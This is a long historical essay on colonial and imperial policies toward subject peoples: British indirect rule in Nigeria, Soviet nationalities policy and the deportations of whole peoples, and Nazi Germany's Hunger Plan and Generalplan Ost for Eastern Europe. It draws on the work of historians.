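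Governments have mostly preferred to apologize without settling whether their policies legally amounted to genocide. Australia apologized in 2008, after an earlier government had refused, and President Joe Biden apologized for the American schools in October 2024. Canada's House of Commons, however, passed a unanimous motion in 2022 calling the residential schools genocide. In July 2025 an official inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria found that colonization there had involved genocide, based on evidence including massacres and child removal, according to International IDEA's *Landmark truth-telling inquiry finds Indigenous Australians faced genocide* (2025). The commissioners disagreed about the findings, Godde reports in *Truth-telling inquiry splits on final report findings*.

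### Indirect rule in Africa

In much of Africa, Britain gave up on turning its subjects into Englishmen. Frederick Lugard, who conquered the Muslim emirates of northern Nigeria between 1900 and 1903, left emirs in charge if they accepted British supremacy. The emirs kept their courts and tax collectors, and the British generally kept Christian missionaries out of Muslim areas. Lugard had too few officials to do much else. In the late 1930s, Britain still had fewer than 400 administrators for Nigeria's 20 million people.

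The system suited the emirates because they already had a bureaucracy. The Igbo and their neighbours in the south-east mostly governed themselves through village assemblies, and had few chiefs for the British to rule through. So the British appointed some, called "warrant chiefs" after the certificates they received. Many used their new courts to enrich themselves. When a rumour spread in 1929 that the government would tax women, thousands of women attacked the courts and demanded that the chiefs resign. Troops and police killed about fifty of them. The British then sent officials to study how the villages had governed themselves before, and replaced the warrant chiefs with councils.

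Even where the office of chief predated British rule, British backing changed what chiefs could do. Before conquest, an unpopular chief risked losing followers to a rival or being deposed by his own council. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani calls the colonial arrangement "decentralized despotism", because the chief made the rules, judged cases and collected the tax, while the British protected him from his subjects. Officials also wrote down "customary law" from the testimony of senior men, who tended to remember it in ways that favoured men like themselves.

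The historian Thomas Spear thinks such accounts exaggerate British power. In his view, officials could not invent traditions at will, because a chief nobody respected could not govern, and Africans kept arguing about what their customs were. The women's revolt supports his view, though the women had to risk their lives to prevail.

Indirect rule protected religion and language much better than the civilizing mission did, but it also kept northern Nigerians away from the schools that led to good jobs. The British also let slavery die out slowly to avoid offending the emirs. They banned slave raids and new enslavement early on, but did not fully abolish the legal status of slavery in the north until 1936.

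### Schools, medicine and widow-burning

Defenders of colonial rule argue that it ended cruel practices and brought schools and medicine. The political scientist Bruce Gilley, who made this case in 2017, adds that many people accepted it, moving to areas where colonial government was strongest, joining its police and sending their children to its schools. But parents who used the schools may not have wanted the conquest that came with them.

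The defenders' best example is *sati*, the burning of Hindu widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. Officials in Bengal recorded more than 8,000 cases between 1815 and 1828. For years the British allowed sati if the widow appeared to consent, because they feared a backlash, but Bentinck banned it in 1829. The reformer Rammohan Roy, a Bengali Brahmin, had campaigned against the practice since about 1818. When other Hindus appealed against the ban to the Privy Council in London, Roy petitioned in support of it. The historian Lata Mani points out that hardly anyone in the debate asked widows. The ban was right whether or not most Hindu men approved of it, because it stopped people from burning women, while forbidding a child to speak Cree had no such justification.

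The schools achieved less. Macaulay wanted an English-speaking class of Indians to spread learning to the rest of the population, but in 1951, four years after independence, only about 18 per cent of Indians could read and write.

Colonial medicine saved many lives, particularly through vaccination, but doctors did not always ask for their patients' consent. From the 1920s to the 1950s, French teams in central Africa rounded up villagers and injected them against sleeping sickness, sometimes with drugs that caused blindness or gangrene. The campaigns reduced the disease but also made people distrust later doctors. The economists Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero found that people in the districts these teams visited most are less likely to consent to a blood test today.

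It is hard to know what would have happened without colonial rule, but Siam, now Thailand, offers one comparison. Its kings hired foreign advisers, built modern schools and ended slavery by 1905, while keeping their own state. Siam was already a strong kingdom, so smaller peoples might not have managed this. Still, Siam shows that a country could adopt European institutions without European rule, and could choose which ones it wanted.

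### Surviving as a people

| People and date | Lives | Land or homes | Religion, language and law | A say in their future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims of Algeria, 1930 | Hundreds of thousands died in the conquest and later famine; numbers then recovered | Settlers took much of the best farmland | Islam, Arabic, Berber and family law kept | Very little: minority representation on local councils |
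| Muslims of northern Nigeria, 1930s | Mostly kept after the conquest | Mostly kept; the government barred white settlement | Kept, with changes to criminal law | Emirs had some; most of their subjects had none |
| American Indians, 1930 | Population recovering from a low around 1900 | Two-thirds of the land they held in 1887 lost | Schools suppressed languages; officials restricted ceremonies | Slight: citizens since 1924, but federal agents ran the reservations |
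| First Nations in Canada, 1950 | Population recovering; pupils no longer died at many times the normal rate | Small reserves | Languages declining; major ceremonies banned until 1951 | Slight: band councils that officials could overrule |
| Aboriginal Australians, 1960 | Population recovering | Almost no legal title to land | Many languages lost, others still strong in remote areas | Almost none |

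The last three peoples were growing in number while governments tried to end their existence as peoples. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow in Montana, told his biographer about his life until the buffalo disappeared, then said, "After this nothing happened." But he lived for decades more, took up farming and went to Washington to defend Crow land. The philosopher Jonathan Lear, in *Radical Hope* (2006), takes the remark almost literally. A Crow man had proved his courage in war against other tribes and fed his family by hunting. Once the government had confined the Crow to a reservation, nothing a man did could count as succeeding, or even failing, at that life.

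A people can still survive such a loss. Most Irish people now speak English, and few would say the Irish have ceased to exist. Peoples also change without anyone forcing them, so losing an old custom need not harm them. It matters more whether they could have kept it. Plenty Coups urged young Crow to go to school because he thought education would protect them from whites, but he made that choice under heavy pressure. The Hopi leaders on Alcatraz had even less choice.

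The schools did not make Indigenous peoples disappear. Former pupils brought the lawsuits that forced Canada to set up its commission, and communities now run their own language classes. In the 2021 census, 1.8 million people in Canada identified as Indigenous, but only about 13 per cent could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language.

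## Why did the Soviet Union build up its nationalities and then deport some of them?

In the 1920s, Soviet officials wrote alphabets for peoples who had never had one, while Canadian teachers were strapping Indigenous children for speaking their own languages. The Soviet government also set up schools, newspapers and local governments for about a hundred nationalities. Between 1937 and 1944, it deported several of them in freight cars to Central Asia and Siberia.

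### A territory for every people

Nearly half the people of the early Soviet Union were not Russian. The Bolsheviks, the communists who had taken power in 1917, believed nations would eventually disappear. But during the civil war nationalism had been much stronger than they expected, especially in Ukraine, and Austria-Hungary had just broken up along national lines. In 1923 they adopted a policy of *korenizatsiia* ("taking root"), usually translated as indigenization.

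According to the historian Terry Martin's *The Soviet Nationalities Policy in the 1930s* (2002), Lenin and Stalin built up the nationalities to prevent non-Russians from feeling that they lived in a Russian empire. They supported what Stalin called the "forms" of nationhood: a territory, native officials, a language, and an identity expressed in folklore, costume and opera. Nikolai Bukharin, another party leader, said in 1923 that when the government taxed non-Russian peasants, their discontent took "a national form". An Uzbek peasant with an Uzbek tax collector might blame the rich instead of the Russians. According to a passage from Martin's book quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Affirmative Action Empire* (2022), Lenin and Stalin thought that once a people had its own institutions, its rich and poor would no longer have a national cause in common.

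Martin's *The Origins of Soviet Ethnic Cleansing* (1998) counts several dozen large republics and provinces, several hundred national districts of 10,000 to 50,000 people, and several thousand townships, some with only 500 people. The publisher's summary of Martin's *The Affirmative Action Empire* gives a total in the tens of thousands, presumably because the book includes the smallest villages. Slezkine's *The USSR as a Communal Apartment* (2016) reports that by 1927 about 94 per cent of Ukrainian and 90 per cent of Belorussian elementary pupils were learning in their own language. In 1928, publishers were producing books in 66 languages, up from 40 in 1913.

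Officials had quotas and deadlines. In December 1929 the Uzbek government gave the staff of several ministries two months to learn Uzbek. In April 1931 Crimea's government ordered that the share of Indigenous officials rise from 29 to 50 per cent by the end of the year. Most of those who stood to gain were Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin deported thirteen years later. According to Martin, though, native languages rarely became more than a formality in government offices.

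Some people did not want the new schools. Belorussian settlers in Siberia preferred Russian ones, and some Indigenous Siberians said reading was useful only for learning Russian ways. One official said, "We cannot take the desires of parents into account." Macaulay had taken a similar view of Indian students' wishes, though he wanted them to learn English, their rulers' language.

The Bolsheviks promoted minority languages but attacked religion and customary law, closing churches and mosques and abolishing Islamic courts. The Ottomans had largely left language, religion and customary law alone. In *As Casas dos Sovietes* (2024), Slezkine compares the Bolsheviks' reasoning on language to that of nineteenth-century missionaries in Kazan, who taught Christianity to non-Russians in their own languages. Lenin similarly wanted schools to teach the same Marxist lessons in every language.

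Slezkine thinks Bolshevik leaders saw national territories as a concession to real grievances, not just a trick to divide and rule. They went on creating them when many party members objected. Martin puts more weight on strategy, but he also thinks Lenin and Stalin believed that nations were real and had to have institutions of their own. The expense of the policy supports both views, since a cynical government could have offered only symbols such as flags and costumes.

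### Kin across the border

The policy also had a foreign purpose, which Martin calls the Piedmont Principle after the state that led the unification of Italy. Finns, Poles, Ukrainians and Romanians lived on both sides of the western frontier. If the Soviet Union treated its own Ukrainians well, Ukrainians in Poland might want to join them. In 1925 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, therefore ordered more national schools, territories and newspapers for minorities near the border than for those in the interior. By then Soviet Ukraine was broadly popular among Ukrainians in Poland.

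But influence could also cross the border in the other direction. The government was weak in the Far East, where the Korean population had tripled in nine years to 168,000, and it worried that Japan, which ruled Korea, might use them. The government rejected a proposal for a Korean autonomous republic. In December 1926 it secretly decided to move slightly over half the Koreans north, away from the frontier, while the number of Korean schools and newspapers kept growing. Local officials had moved only 1,342 people by the end of 1930.

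The small territories also made neighbours more hostile to each other. Everyone now lived in a territory regarded as one nationality's homeland, and people of other nationalities could be told to leave. A typical remark in a police report was "Get out of Uzbekistan, go to your own Turkmenistan." In Kazakhstan, officials had removed Russian settlers from land taken from Kazakh nomads under the tsars. After the government ordered a stop to the removals, Kazakhs kept driving settlers out for years.

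### Collectivization and famine

In 1929 Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms. That autumn, thousands of ethnic Germans camped around Moscow and demanded visas to emigrate. Foreign newspapers reported this, and the embarrassed government let 5,461 go and sent 9,730 home. In early 1930 crowds of up to 2,000 Poles marched towards the Polish border, while the worst peasant uprising of the period broke out in the same region. In March the Politburo ordered the deportation of 13,000 to 18,500 families of *kulaks*, or supposedly rich peasants, from Ukraine and Belorussia, starting with Poles. Martin considers this the first Soviet case of ethnic cleansing. Yet in 1932 the government created a new Polish district on the border.

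Famine killed about 1.5 million people in Kazakhstan between 1930 and 1933, including some 1.3 million Kazakhs, more than a third of all Kazakhs. Officials had seized the nomads' animals to feed the cities and forced them to settle in places where they could not survive without herds. More than a million people fled, and the Kazakhs became a minority in their own republic. The historian Sarah Cameron found no evidence that Stalin wanted to eliminate them as a group. He wanted to end nomadic life, and kept taking livestock even when the results were obvious.

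Most estimates put the number of people who died in Ukraine's famine of 1932–33 between 3.5 and 5 million. Historians disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation. Martin, replying in Reviews in History to a critic of his book *The Affirmative Action Empire*, says Stalin did not. In his account, forced collectivization, heavy grain exports and a mediocre harvest caused the shortage, and Stalin then chose to make the grain-growing regions starve so that the army and the cities could eat. But Stalin blamed Ukrainian nationalists and Polish agents when the peasants failed to deliver enough grain. "We may lose Ukraine," he wrote to his colleague Lazar Kaganovich in August 1932.

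Martin also writes that "almost all serious scholars" agree that the famine was not intentional genocide, but this overstated the agreement even then. The historians Andrea Graziosi and Norman Naimark have argued that it was genocide. Their best evidence is an order of January 1933, in which Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, told the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a largely Ukrainian-speaking area to the east. Over the next two months, police caught more than 200,000 people and sent most of them home, where there was little or no food. At the same time, the government was arresting Ukrainian writers and teachers.

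But Russian peasants on the Volga also starved, and Stalin reduced Ukraine's grain quota several times, though too late and by too little. Most schools in the republic went on teaching in Ukrainian. The evidence that Stalin knowingly let Ukrainian peasants starve to break their resistance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that he wanted the nation to disappear. The famine may still count legally as genocide, because the Genocide Convention also covers an intent to destroy part of a group.

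### Enemy nations

According to Martin, Stalin had decided by the end of 1932 that national institutions were strengthening nationalism instead of weakening it, as they were meant to. Leaders of the republics were using the policy to argue with Moscow, the non-Russian regions had resisted collectivization harder, and Russian party members resented the favours given to non-Russians. On 14 December the Politburo blamed careless "Ukrainization" for the failure to collect grain and ended it in the Kuban. The government deported about 60,000 Cossacks from the region and replaced them with 14,090 soldiers and their relatives. It still called the deportees kulaks, but this was the first time it had deported the populations of whole towns.

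The Soviet state soon began choosing whom to deport by nationality. In early 1935 the police removed about 41,650 people from two border regions of Ukraine. Germans and Poles were only a few per cent of the local population but 57 per cent of the deportees. In the springs of 1935 and 1936, the police deported some 30,000 Finns from the Leningrad region, about 30 per cent of the Finns who lived there.

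In July 1937, during the mass arrests known as the Great Terror, the secret police began its "national operations" with an order against Germans who worked in military plants and transport. The largest operation, against Poles, followed in August, and later ones targeted Latvians, Finns, Greeks, Koreans and others. By November 1938 these operations had led to 335,513 convictions and 247,157 executions, more than a third of all executions in the Terror. Nearly three-quarters of those convicted were shot, compared with about half in the parallel operation against "kulaks, criminals and other anti-Soviet elements". Not all the victims belonged to the targeted nationalities, but Martin estimates that these minorities made up about a quarter of the arrests in the two operations combined and only 1.6 per cent of the Soviet population.

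The police also hunted the *Kharbintsy*, railway workers who had returned from Harbin in northern China. Most were ethnic Russians. Martin takes this as evidence that Soviet leaders feared foreign connections more than they hated non-Russians. The argument is good, because Russian nationalism would not explain why the police shot them.

### How the deportations worked

The Koreans were the first nationality the government deported in its entirety. Stalin and Molotov's draft of 18 August 1937 would have moved 44,023 people from twelve border districts. Three days later the plan covered 135,343. In September a senior police official, V. V. Chernyshev, asked permission to deport every remaining Korean in the region. He argued that those left behind would be angry about the deportation of their relatives and therefore useful to Japan. By the end of October the police had sent 171,781 people to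 Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. One collective farmer guessed that the government would create a Korean autonomous province there. His guess had some basis, since the police also moved a Korean newspaper, a publishing house and a teachers' college.

After Germany invaded in June 1941, Stalin abolished the Volga German republic and deported its people, then most other Soviet Germans. The decree of 28 August claimed that tens of thousands of spies and saboteurs were waiting among them for a signal from Germany. The later deportations came after the Red Army had driven German forces out of the North Caucasus and Crimea. Von Geldern, in *Deportation of Minorities*, puts the number deported in 1943–44 at about a million.

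The Soviet Union deported the Chechens and Ingush, Muslim peoples of the North Caucasus, in February 1944. Soldiers had moved into their villages weeks earlier, supposedly to rest and train. On 23 February, the Red Army's holiday, officers called the men to public meetings, surrounded and disarmed them, and gave families an hour or two to pack. Trucks took them to the railway. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR, reports that 180 trains removed around 500,000 people in just over a week. It says that such deportations diverted some 20,000 police troops from the war, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, reported using 19,000 officers and up to 100,000 soldiers on this one. Survivors say that troops at the mountain village of Khaibakh burned several hundred people who could not travel, though historians dispute the main document cited for this.

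The Crimean Tatars had even less time. Pohl's *The 1944 Soviet Deportation of Crimean Tatars to Uzbekistan and the Urals* dates the decision to 11 May 1944 and the round-up to 18–20 May. More than 150,000 arrived in Uzbekistan that summer.

The police recorded 1,272 deaths on the Chechen and Ingush trains and 191 on the Crimean ones. These figures are probably too low, and one estimate for the Crimean Tatars is almost 8,000. But most victims died after they arrived, from hunger, cold, typhus and malaria. The deportees lived in "special settlements" under police commandants and could not leave without permission. By October 1948 settlement officials had recorded 146,892 deaths and 28,120 births among the four deported peoples of the North Caucasus.

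The numbers moved in the table come mainly from *Soviet mass deportations of the 1940s*.

| People | Removed | Number moved | Deaths | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans | 1937 | 172,000 | Estimates from 16,500 to 50,000 | Free to move after Stalin's death; most stayed in Central Asia |
| Volga Germans | 1941 | 366,000, and over 800,000 other Soviet Germans | Up to about 229,000 among all Soviet Germans | Republic never restored |
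| Kalmyks | December 1943 | 92,000 | 16,594 recorded by October 1948, about 18 per cent | Yes, from 1957 |
| Chechens, Ingush, Karachai and Balkars | November 1943 to March 1944 | 362,000, 134,000, 68,000 and 37,000 | 146,892 recorded by October 1948, about 25 per cent; some estimates are much higher | Yes, from 1957 |
| Crimean Tatars | May 1944 | 183,000 to almost 200,000 | 44,887 recorded by October 1948 among all Crimean deportees, about 20 per cent; Tatar activists' own survey found 46 per cent | Not until the late 1980s |

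In 1948 the government declared the wartime deportations permanent and set a penalty of 20 years in the labour camps for leaving, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Exile and the empire* (2024). Local people were often hostile, and in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rumours spread that the Chechens and Ingush were cannibals.

Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, denounced some of these deportations in a secret speech to the party in February 1956. He named the Kalmyks and the peoples of the North Caucasus, but not the Germans or the Crimean Tatars. He said that the Ukrainians had avoided deportation only because there were too many of them and nowhere to put them. Many Chechens set off for home that year without permission, some carrying the bones of relatives who had died in exile. In January 1957 the government restored their republic, but left one disputed Ingush district with neighbouring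 North Ossetia.

The Soviet government released the Crimean Tatars from police supervision in April 1956 but forbade them to go home. The Germans also had no homeland to return to, and most eventually left the country. *Deportation and Destruction Soviet Germans* records that almost 1.6 million emigrated to Germany between 1987 and 1997.

### Why other peoples kept their republics

Stalin never gave up on national institutions. He abolished the thousands of small national territories, but 51 larger ones remained in 1939, with their own officials, schools and publishers. Uzbekistan received its own academy of sciences in November 1943, half a year before the deported Crimean Tatars arrived there. On 1 February 1944, three weeks before the police rounded up the Chechens, a new law let the main republics set up their own foreign ministries.

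The Soviet policies of building some nations and destroying others both rested on the belief that a nationality was a real political body with a will of its own. A government that believes this can reward a whole people for loyalty or punish a whole people for treason. In the 1920s Soviet citizens could choose their nationality, but from 1938 they had to take their parents' nationality in their passports and could not change it. At the same time, newspapers and schoolbooks began to praise the Russians as first among equals.

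Moscow also had practical reasons. It needed Georgians and Uzbeks to govern Georgia and Uzbekistan, as most empires have needed intermediaries. The deported peoples were a small part of the non-Russian population, and Stalin could replace them with settlers, which he could not have done with the Ukrainians.

### Security, ideology or revenge?

Security concerns explain fairly well which minorities the Soviet Union targeted before the war. Nearly all of them had a foreign state or a large community of kin across the border, as Mylonas's theory of foreign support predicts. The targets also changed with foreign policy. After 1945, when Poland and Romania became communist allies, Poles and Romanians became "friends" again. But the threat was mostly imaginary, and even the police did not claim that the average Korean farmer had done anything for Japan.

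ibiblio's *Deportations* lists the official reasons for the deportations of 1943–44, which included resistance to Soviet rule, separatism and collaboration with the Germans. Some people had collaborated, and Chechen rebels had fought the government during the war. But German troops reached only the edge of the Chechen-Ingush republic. HLRN's *Crimean Tatar Deportations* says that most of the 20,000 Crimean Tatars in German units had already retreated with the German army. The trains therefore carried mainly women, children and old people, along with communist officials and, later, Red Army veterans. Many Russians and Ukrainians had also served the Germans, but Stalin did not deport their nations. Some historians suspect that he was clearing Muslims from the approaches to Turkey before putting pressure on it, which may explain why he removed the Meskhetian Turks from the border in November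 1944. It doesn't explain why he deported the Kalmyks, who were Buddhists and lived far from Turkey.

Revenge fits the timing of 1943–44 better, since the deportations followed the Red Army's return and removed people who could no longer help Germany. Neither motive explains why the police took everyone. The explanation also has to include Soviet ideas about nationality. The historian Eric Weitz called Soviet policy racial politics without the concept of race, because descent alone decided who was deported. Francine Hirsch, another historian, replied that Soviet leaders did not believe in inborn racial traits and never tried to kill every member of a people. The Chechens' later return supports Hirsch, but the Chechen children who died in Kazakhstan in 1944 had still been deported because of their ancestry.

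The European Parliament called the Chechen deportation genocide in 2004, and Ukraine's parliament did the same for the Crimean Tatar deportation in 2015. Soviet officials tried to end these peoples' existence as nations by abolishing their republics, renaming their towns and closing their schools. The Genocide Convention doesn't cover those measures, so the legal case depends on the deaths. Officials assigned the deportees to farms and sent some food, which suggests that they wanted them alive as workers, but they had also moved hundreds of thousands of people in winter to places with no housing.

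### Favoured and deported peoples

| People and date | Lives | Land or homes | Religion, language and law | A say in their future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbeks, 1939 | Mostly kept, though thousands died in the Terror | Homes kept; farmland collectivized | Language promoted; Islam suppressed and its courts abolished | Many local posts, but Moscow made policy |
| Ukrainians, 1934 | Roughly one in eight dead | Homes mostly kept; farmland collectivized | Language kept in most schools; churches suppressed and many intellectuals arrested | Slight, and less than in the 1920s |
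| Kazakhs, 1934 | More than a third dead | Herds lost, and with them the use of the pastures | Language kept; nomadic life and Islamic law destroyed | Slight |
| Koreans, 1940 | Perhaps a tenth to more than a quarter dead | Lost; resettled on new collective farms | A newspaper and a theatre kept; schools switched to Russian | None |
| Chechens and Ingush, 1950 | About a quarter dead by the official count | Lost | Islam and the languages survived at home, without schools or books | None |
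| Crimean Tatars, 1950 | A fifth to nearly a half dead | Lost | Language survived at home; mosques and schools in Crimea closed or destroyed | None |

Uzbeks and Ukrainians had little real say in 1939. The constitution gave their republics the right to leave the Soviet Union, but anyone who proposed using it would have been shot. Still, the republics had their own borders, parliaments and officials when Moscow's control weakened, and in 1991 all fifteen became independent states. Chechnya was only an autonomous republic inside Russia. When its leaders declared independence that year, Moscow refused to recognize it, and in 1994 the Russian army invaded. The Crimean Tatars who returned home found other families living in their houses, and in 2014 they came under Russian rule again.

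## What future did Nazi Germany plan for the peoples of Eastern Europe?

Stalin deported whole peoples, but he left most of the larger nationalities with their own republics, schools and officials. Between 1940 and 1943, German officials drew up plans for much of the same region, covering Poland, the Baltic countries, Belarus, Ukraine and western Russia. Under these plans, no conquered people would have a republic, schools or officials of its own. Enough of the plans survive for historians to compare what Germany did during the war with what it intended to do after winning.

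### Four years of school

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had been in charge of settling Germans in conquered Poland since October 1939. On 25 May 1940 he gave Hitler a six-page memorandum on the "alien" peoples living there. According to *Himmler writes crucial memo*, written policy was rare at this level because Hitler usually stated his wishes orally and left subordinates to compete over how to fulfil them. Thompson (2004), in *Himmler*, reproduces the memorandum in the translation used at the Nuremberg trials.

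Himmler wanted to split the population into "as many parts and fragments as possible". Ukrainians, Belarusians and smaller groups such as the Kashubians could each have their own mayors and local policemen, but no higher officials. Earlier empires had also dealt with each community separately, but Himmler wanted the communities to disappear, the Kashubians within four or five years and the Ukrainians somewhat later. He intended the same for the Poles.

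Non-Germans would have four years of school. Children would learn to count to 500 at most, to write their names, and to believe that God had commanded them to obey the Germans, but Himmler did not think they needed to read. Parents who wanted more schooling for a child would have to apply to the SS. If officials judged the child racially fit, they would send the child to a school in Germany permanently, and the parents would have to either give the child up or move to Germany too. The SS would also examine all children between six and ten every year and take the ones it wanted. Himmler insisted that Germans treat these children well and never call them "Polacks". Everybody else would become a "people of laborers without leaders", available for work on roads, in quarries and on building sites.

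Himmler considered this the mildest method if one rejected physical extermination as "Bolshevist" and un-German. He hoped the Jews would emigrate to Africa or some other colony. But German units had already shot tens of thousands of Polish teachers, priests, landowners and officials. Thirteen months later, Himmler's men began shooting Soviet Jews.

Hitler called the memorandum "very good and correct" and asked for only a few copies. Senior officials had to confirm that they knew it was a directive, but Himmler forbade their offices to include it in any orders they issued.

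### The Hunger Plan

Germany could not feed itself in a long war, because the British navy was blocking its imports. Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the food ministry, thought the Soviet Union could make up the shortfall. According to Gibbons (1977), Backe argued that the Soviet government had been feeding industrial workers and the people of poorer farming areas with the surplus from the fertile black-earth regions. Germany could redirect seven to ten million tonnes of this grain a year to its own use, which would leave the people who had been eating it with nothing.

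Senior civil servants met on 2 May 1941 to discuss the coming invasion. According to the minutes, held in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg collection, all the German armed forces would have to live on food from Russia in the third year of the war, and "tens of millions" of people would starve as a result. Kay argues that Backe's idea became state policy, with the support of the military leadership, the ministries and the political elite.

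*The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, a reply to Kay, objects that the minutes are the only source for the discussion, and that historians have built sweeping theories on single documents. This is a fair reason for caution about how far the meeting committed the army. But economic guidelines issued three weeks later made the same point as the minutes in more detail, predicting that many tens of millions of people in the cities and the northern forest zone would become superfluous and would die or have to move to Siberia.

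The German army never had enough soldiers to seal off whole regions, and peasants and townspeople went on trading. The Germans also needed railwaymen and factory workers, who had to eat. Hunger therefore killed mainly people who could not go out to look for food. Germany captured 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, and about 3.3 million of them died. Some were shot, but most died of starvation, cold and disease in the camps, around two million of the total by the spring of 1942. German forces cut off Leningrad in September 1941, with orders not to accept a surrender, and some 800,000 or more civilians died before the siege ended in January 1944. Others starved in occupied cities such as Kharkov. *The Hunger Plan*, published by Zwangsarbeit in Berlin, quotes a survivor who remembered famine there in the first months of the occupation. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that German policy starved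 about 4.2 million Soviet citizens, including prisoners.

### The versions of Generalplan Ost

Generalplan Ost ("General Plan East") set out what Germany would build after the war that the Hunger Plan was meant to win. Its main author was Konrad Meyer, a professor of agriculture in Berlin who ran Himmler's planning office. *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*, by Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues, counts five versions, four from Himmler's settlement administration and one from the Reich Security Main Office, which ran the secret police.

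| Version | What survives | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer, early 1940 | The text | Germanize the annexed west of Poland through mass expulsions |
| Meyer, July 1941 | Text lost | Extend this to the rest of Poland and areas farther east |
| Security Office, November 1941 | Only another official's comments | Remove 31 million of 45 million people over about 30 years |
| Meyer, June 1942 | The full text and a summary | Settle 4.8 million people over 25 years |
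| "General Settlement Plan", 1942–43 | Fragments | Add the Czech lands, Estonia, Latvia, Alsace-Lorraine and parts of Slovenia, and finish in 20 years |

The best-known figures come from the Security Office's draft, which historians have never seen. Erhard Wetzel, a racial specialist in the ministry for the occupied East, wrote in April 1942 that it would have removed 80 to 85 per cent of Poles, 75 per cent of Belarusians and 65 per cent of western Ukrainians. Officials expected to Germanize about half the Czechs and remove the rest, though the Czech lands entered the settlement plans only later that year. Lernen aus der Geschichte reports that the draft would have moved the ethnic frontier 1,000 kilometres east.

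Wetzel thought the draft's population figure was wrong. He put the population at 60 to 65 million, of whom 46 to 51 million would have to be removed. The official destination was Siberia. Nobody had arranged food or housing there, and the historian Isabel Heinemann, in Madajczyk and Popieliński's *Social Engineering* (2014), interprets "evacuation to Siberia" as destruction. Wetzel wrote that Germany obviously could not liquidate the Poles as it was liquidating the Jews, because the guilt would burden Germans far into the future. He suggested sending some educated Poles to Brazil.

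Meyer's plan of June 1942 proposed three large settlement areas, one of them around Leningrad, and a chain of 36 fortified settlements. It counted the annexed parts of Poland as German once Germans owned the land and held the professional, office and skilled jobs. Of the 7.2 million people there, 4 million would be German. The other 3.2 million could be little more than farmhands and unskilled workers.

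Farther east, Meyer wrote, Germany could not do without the work of the people already living there. He therefore proposed moving them onto other collective-farm land and letting them own it, instead of deporting them. But he also planned to set up huge forced-labour projects and to shrink the cities drastically. His tables subtract three million people from the population of the Leningrad region, though Heinemann (2021), in *Raumordnung im Nationalsozialismus*, notes that the words "annihilation" and "starvation" do not appear in the plan.

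### The murder of the Jews

Every version assumed that the Jews would be gone. The Security Office's figures left out five or six million of them. The killing was well under way by the time Wetzel wrote his comments. SS units began shooting Jewish men in the occupied Soviet Union in June 1941, and within about two months they were killing women and children too. The first permanent death camp opened in western Poland that December. By 1945 Germany and its helpers had murdered about six million Jews, some three million of them from Poland.

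The settlement programme made this worse. Officials expelled Jews to make room for German settlers and crowded them into ghettos, then cited the hunger and disease there as reasons for a "final" solution. Settlers received the victims' houses, furniture and clothes. In their internal reports, the killers often called murder "resettlement". Heinemann and colleagues think this was more than a euphemism, because the killers saw murder as part of settling the East.

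The wish for land can't explain the whole genocide. Germany also deported Jews from the Netherlands, Greece and Hungary, where it had no plans to take farmland, and it continued in 1944, when it was losing the East and badly needed workers. Hillgruber, in *War in the East and the Extermination of the Jews*, starts instead from antisemitic doctrine and Hitler's fixed idea that Bolshevism was the rule of Jews over the Slavs. On this view, Hitler saw the Jews as an enemy he had to destroy wherever they lived, and the Slavs as a population he could starve, move or put to work as it suited him.

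### Expulsions and stolen children

In occupied Poland, the Germans expelled about 800,000 non-Jewish Poles from their homes to make room for settlers and took about 1.7 million people to Germany as forced labourers. They settled more than 700,000 Germans in the annexed regions, many of them from the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union.

The SS carried out the largest trial of the plan outside the annexed regions around Zamość, in south-eastern Poland, in 1942 and 1943. It sent villagers it considered dangerous to concentration camps and those fit for work to forced labour, and took children it judged suitable for Germanization. Heinemann says about 50,000 people were expelled and 8,000 killed, while Polish historians often say around 110,000 were expelled. About 13,000 Germans moved onto the empty farms. Polish partisans then attacked the settlers' villages, and Hans Frank, the German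 governor, complained to Hitler that the expulsions were causing unrest.

Taking children to raise as Germans conflicted with Nazi doctrine, because Hitler had written in *Mein Kampf* that only land could be Germanized, never people. SS examiners justified it by claiming that a child with a straight nose, fair hair and blue eyes must have forgotten German ancestors. Heinemann and colleagues estimate that the SS took between 20,000 and 50,000 children from Poland, and older Polish estimates reach 200,000.

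Tamara, from a town in eastern Galicia, was seven when SS examiners selected her and her two younger brothers in 1943. The SS had shot her father, and her mother had died in a camp. Officials separated the children and gave Tamara to a German family, who were told that she was a German orphan from Odessa and that the Russians had shot her parents. She later told Heinemann that she was still trying to find out exactly what had happened to them.

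### Too few settlers and too few workers

Himmler had trouble finding settlers for his new empire. By March 1942 his agencies had brought 511,000 ethnic Germans "home" from Eastern Europe, but 131,000 of them were still in transit camps. In 1941 the SS moved 45,000 Germans out of Lithuania. The next year it began to send 22,000 of them back, and 22,000 local people lost their farms to make room for them.

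The need for labour also constrained these plans. In the autumn of 1941, after Germany had failed to win quickly, Hitler agreed to use Soviet prisoners as workers in Germany. By then many were too weak to work, but death rates fell during 1942. Millions of Poles and Soviet civilians spent the rest of the war working in German factories and fields because Germany needed them alive. The need for labour kept some Jews alive for a time, but it did not save most of them.

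After the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, the army began to lose the land Meyer was planning to settle, and the ethnic Germans there fled west. The planners officially stopped work on the general plan in the second half of that year. In a letter of September 1943, printed in FCIT's *Heinrich Himmler*, Himmler ordered that no person, animal or house should remain in evacuated parts of Ukraine and that every well should be poisoned.

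### Was this settled policy?

Meyer said after the war that his plans had been theoretical studies for peacetime. One of his former staff testified that the plans would have raised living standards, even for the Poles who remained. In 1948 an American court at Nuremberg acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity, partly because Germany had never carried out the June 1942 plan. The court convicted him only of belonging to the SS, and he was released.

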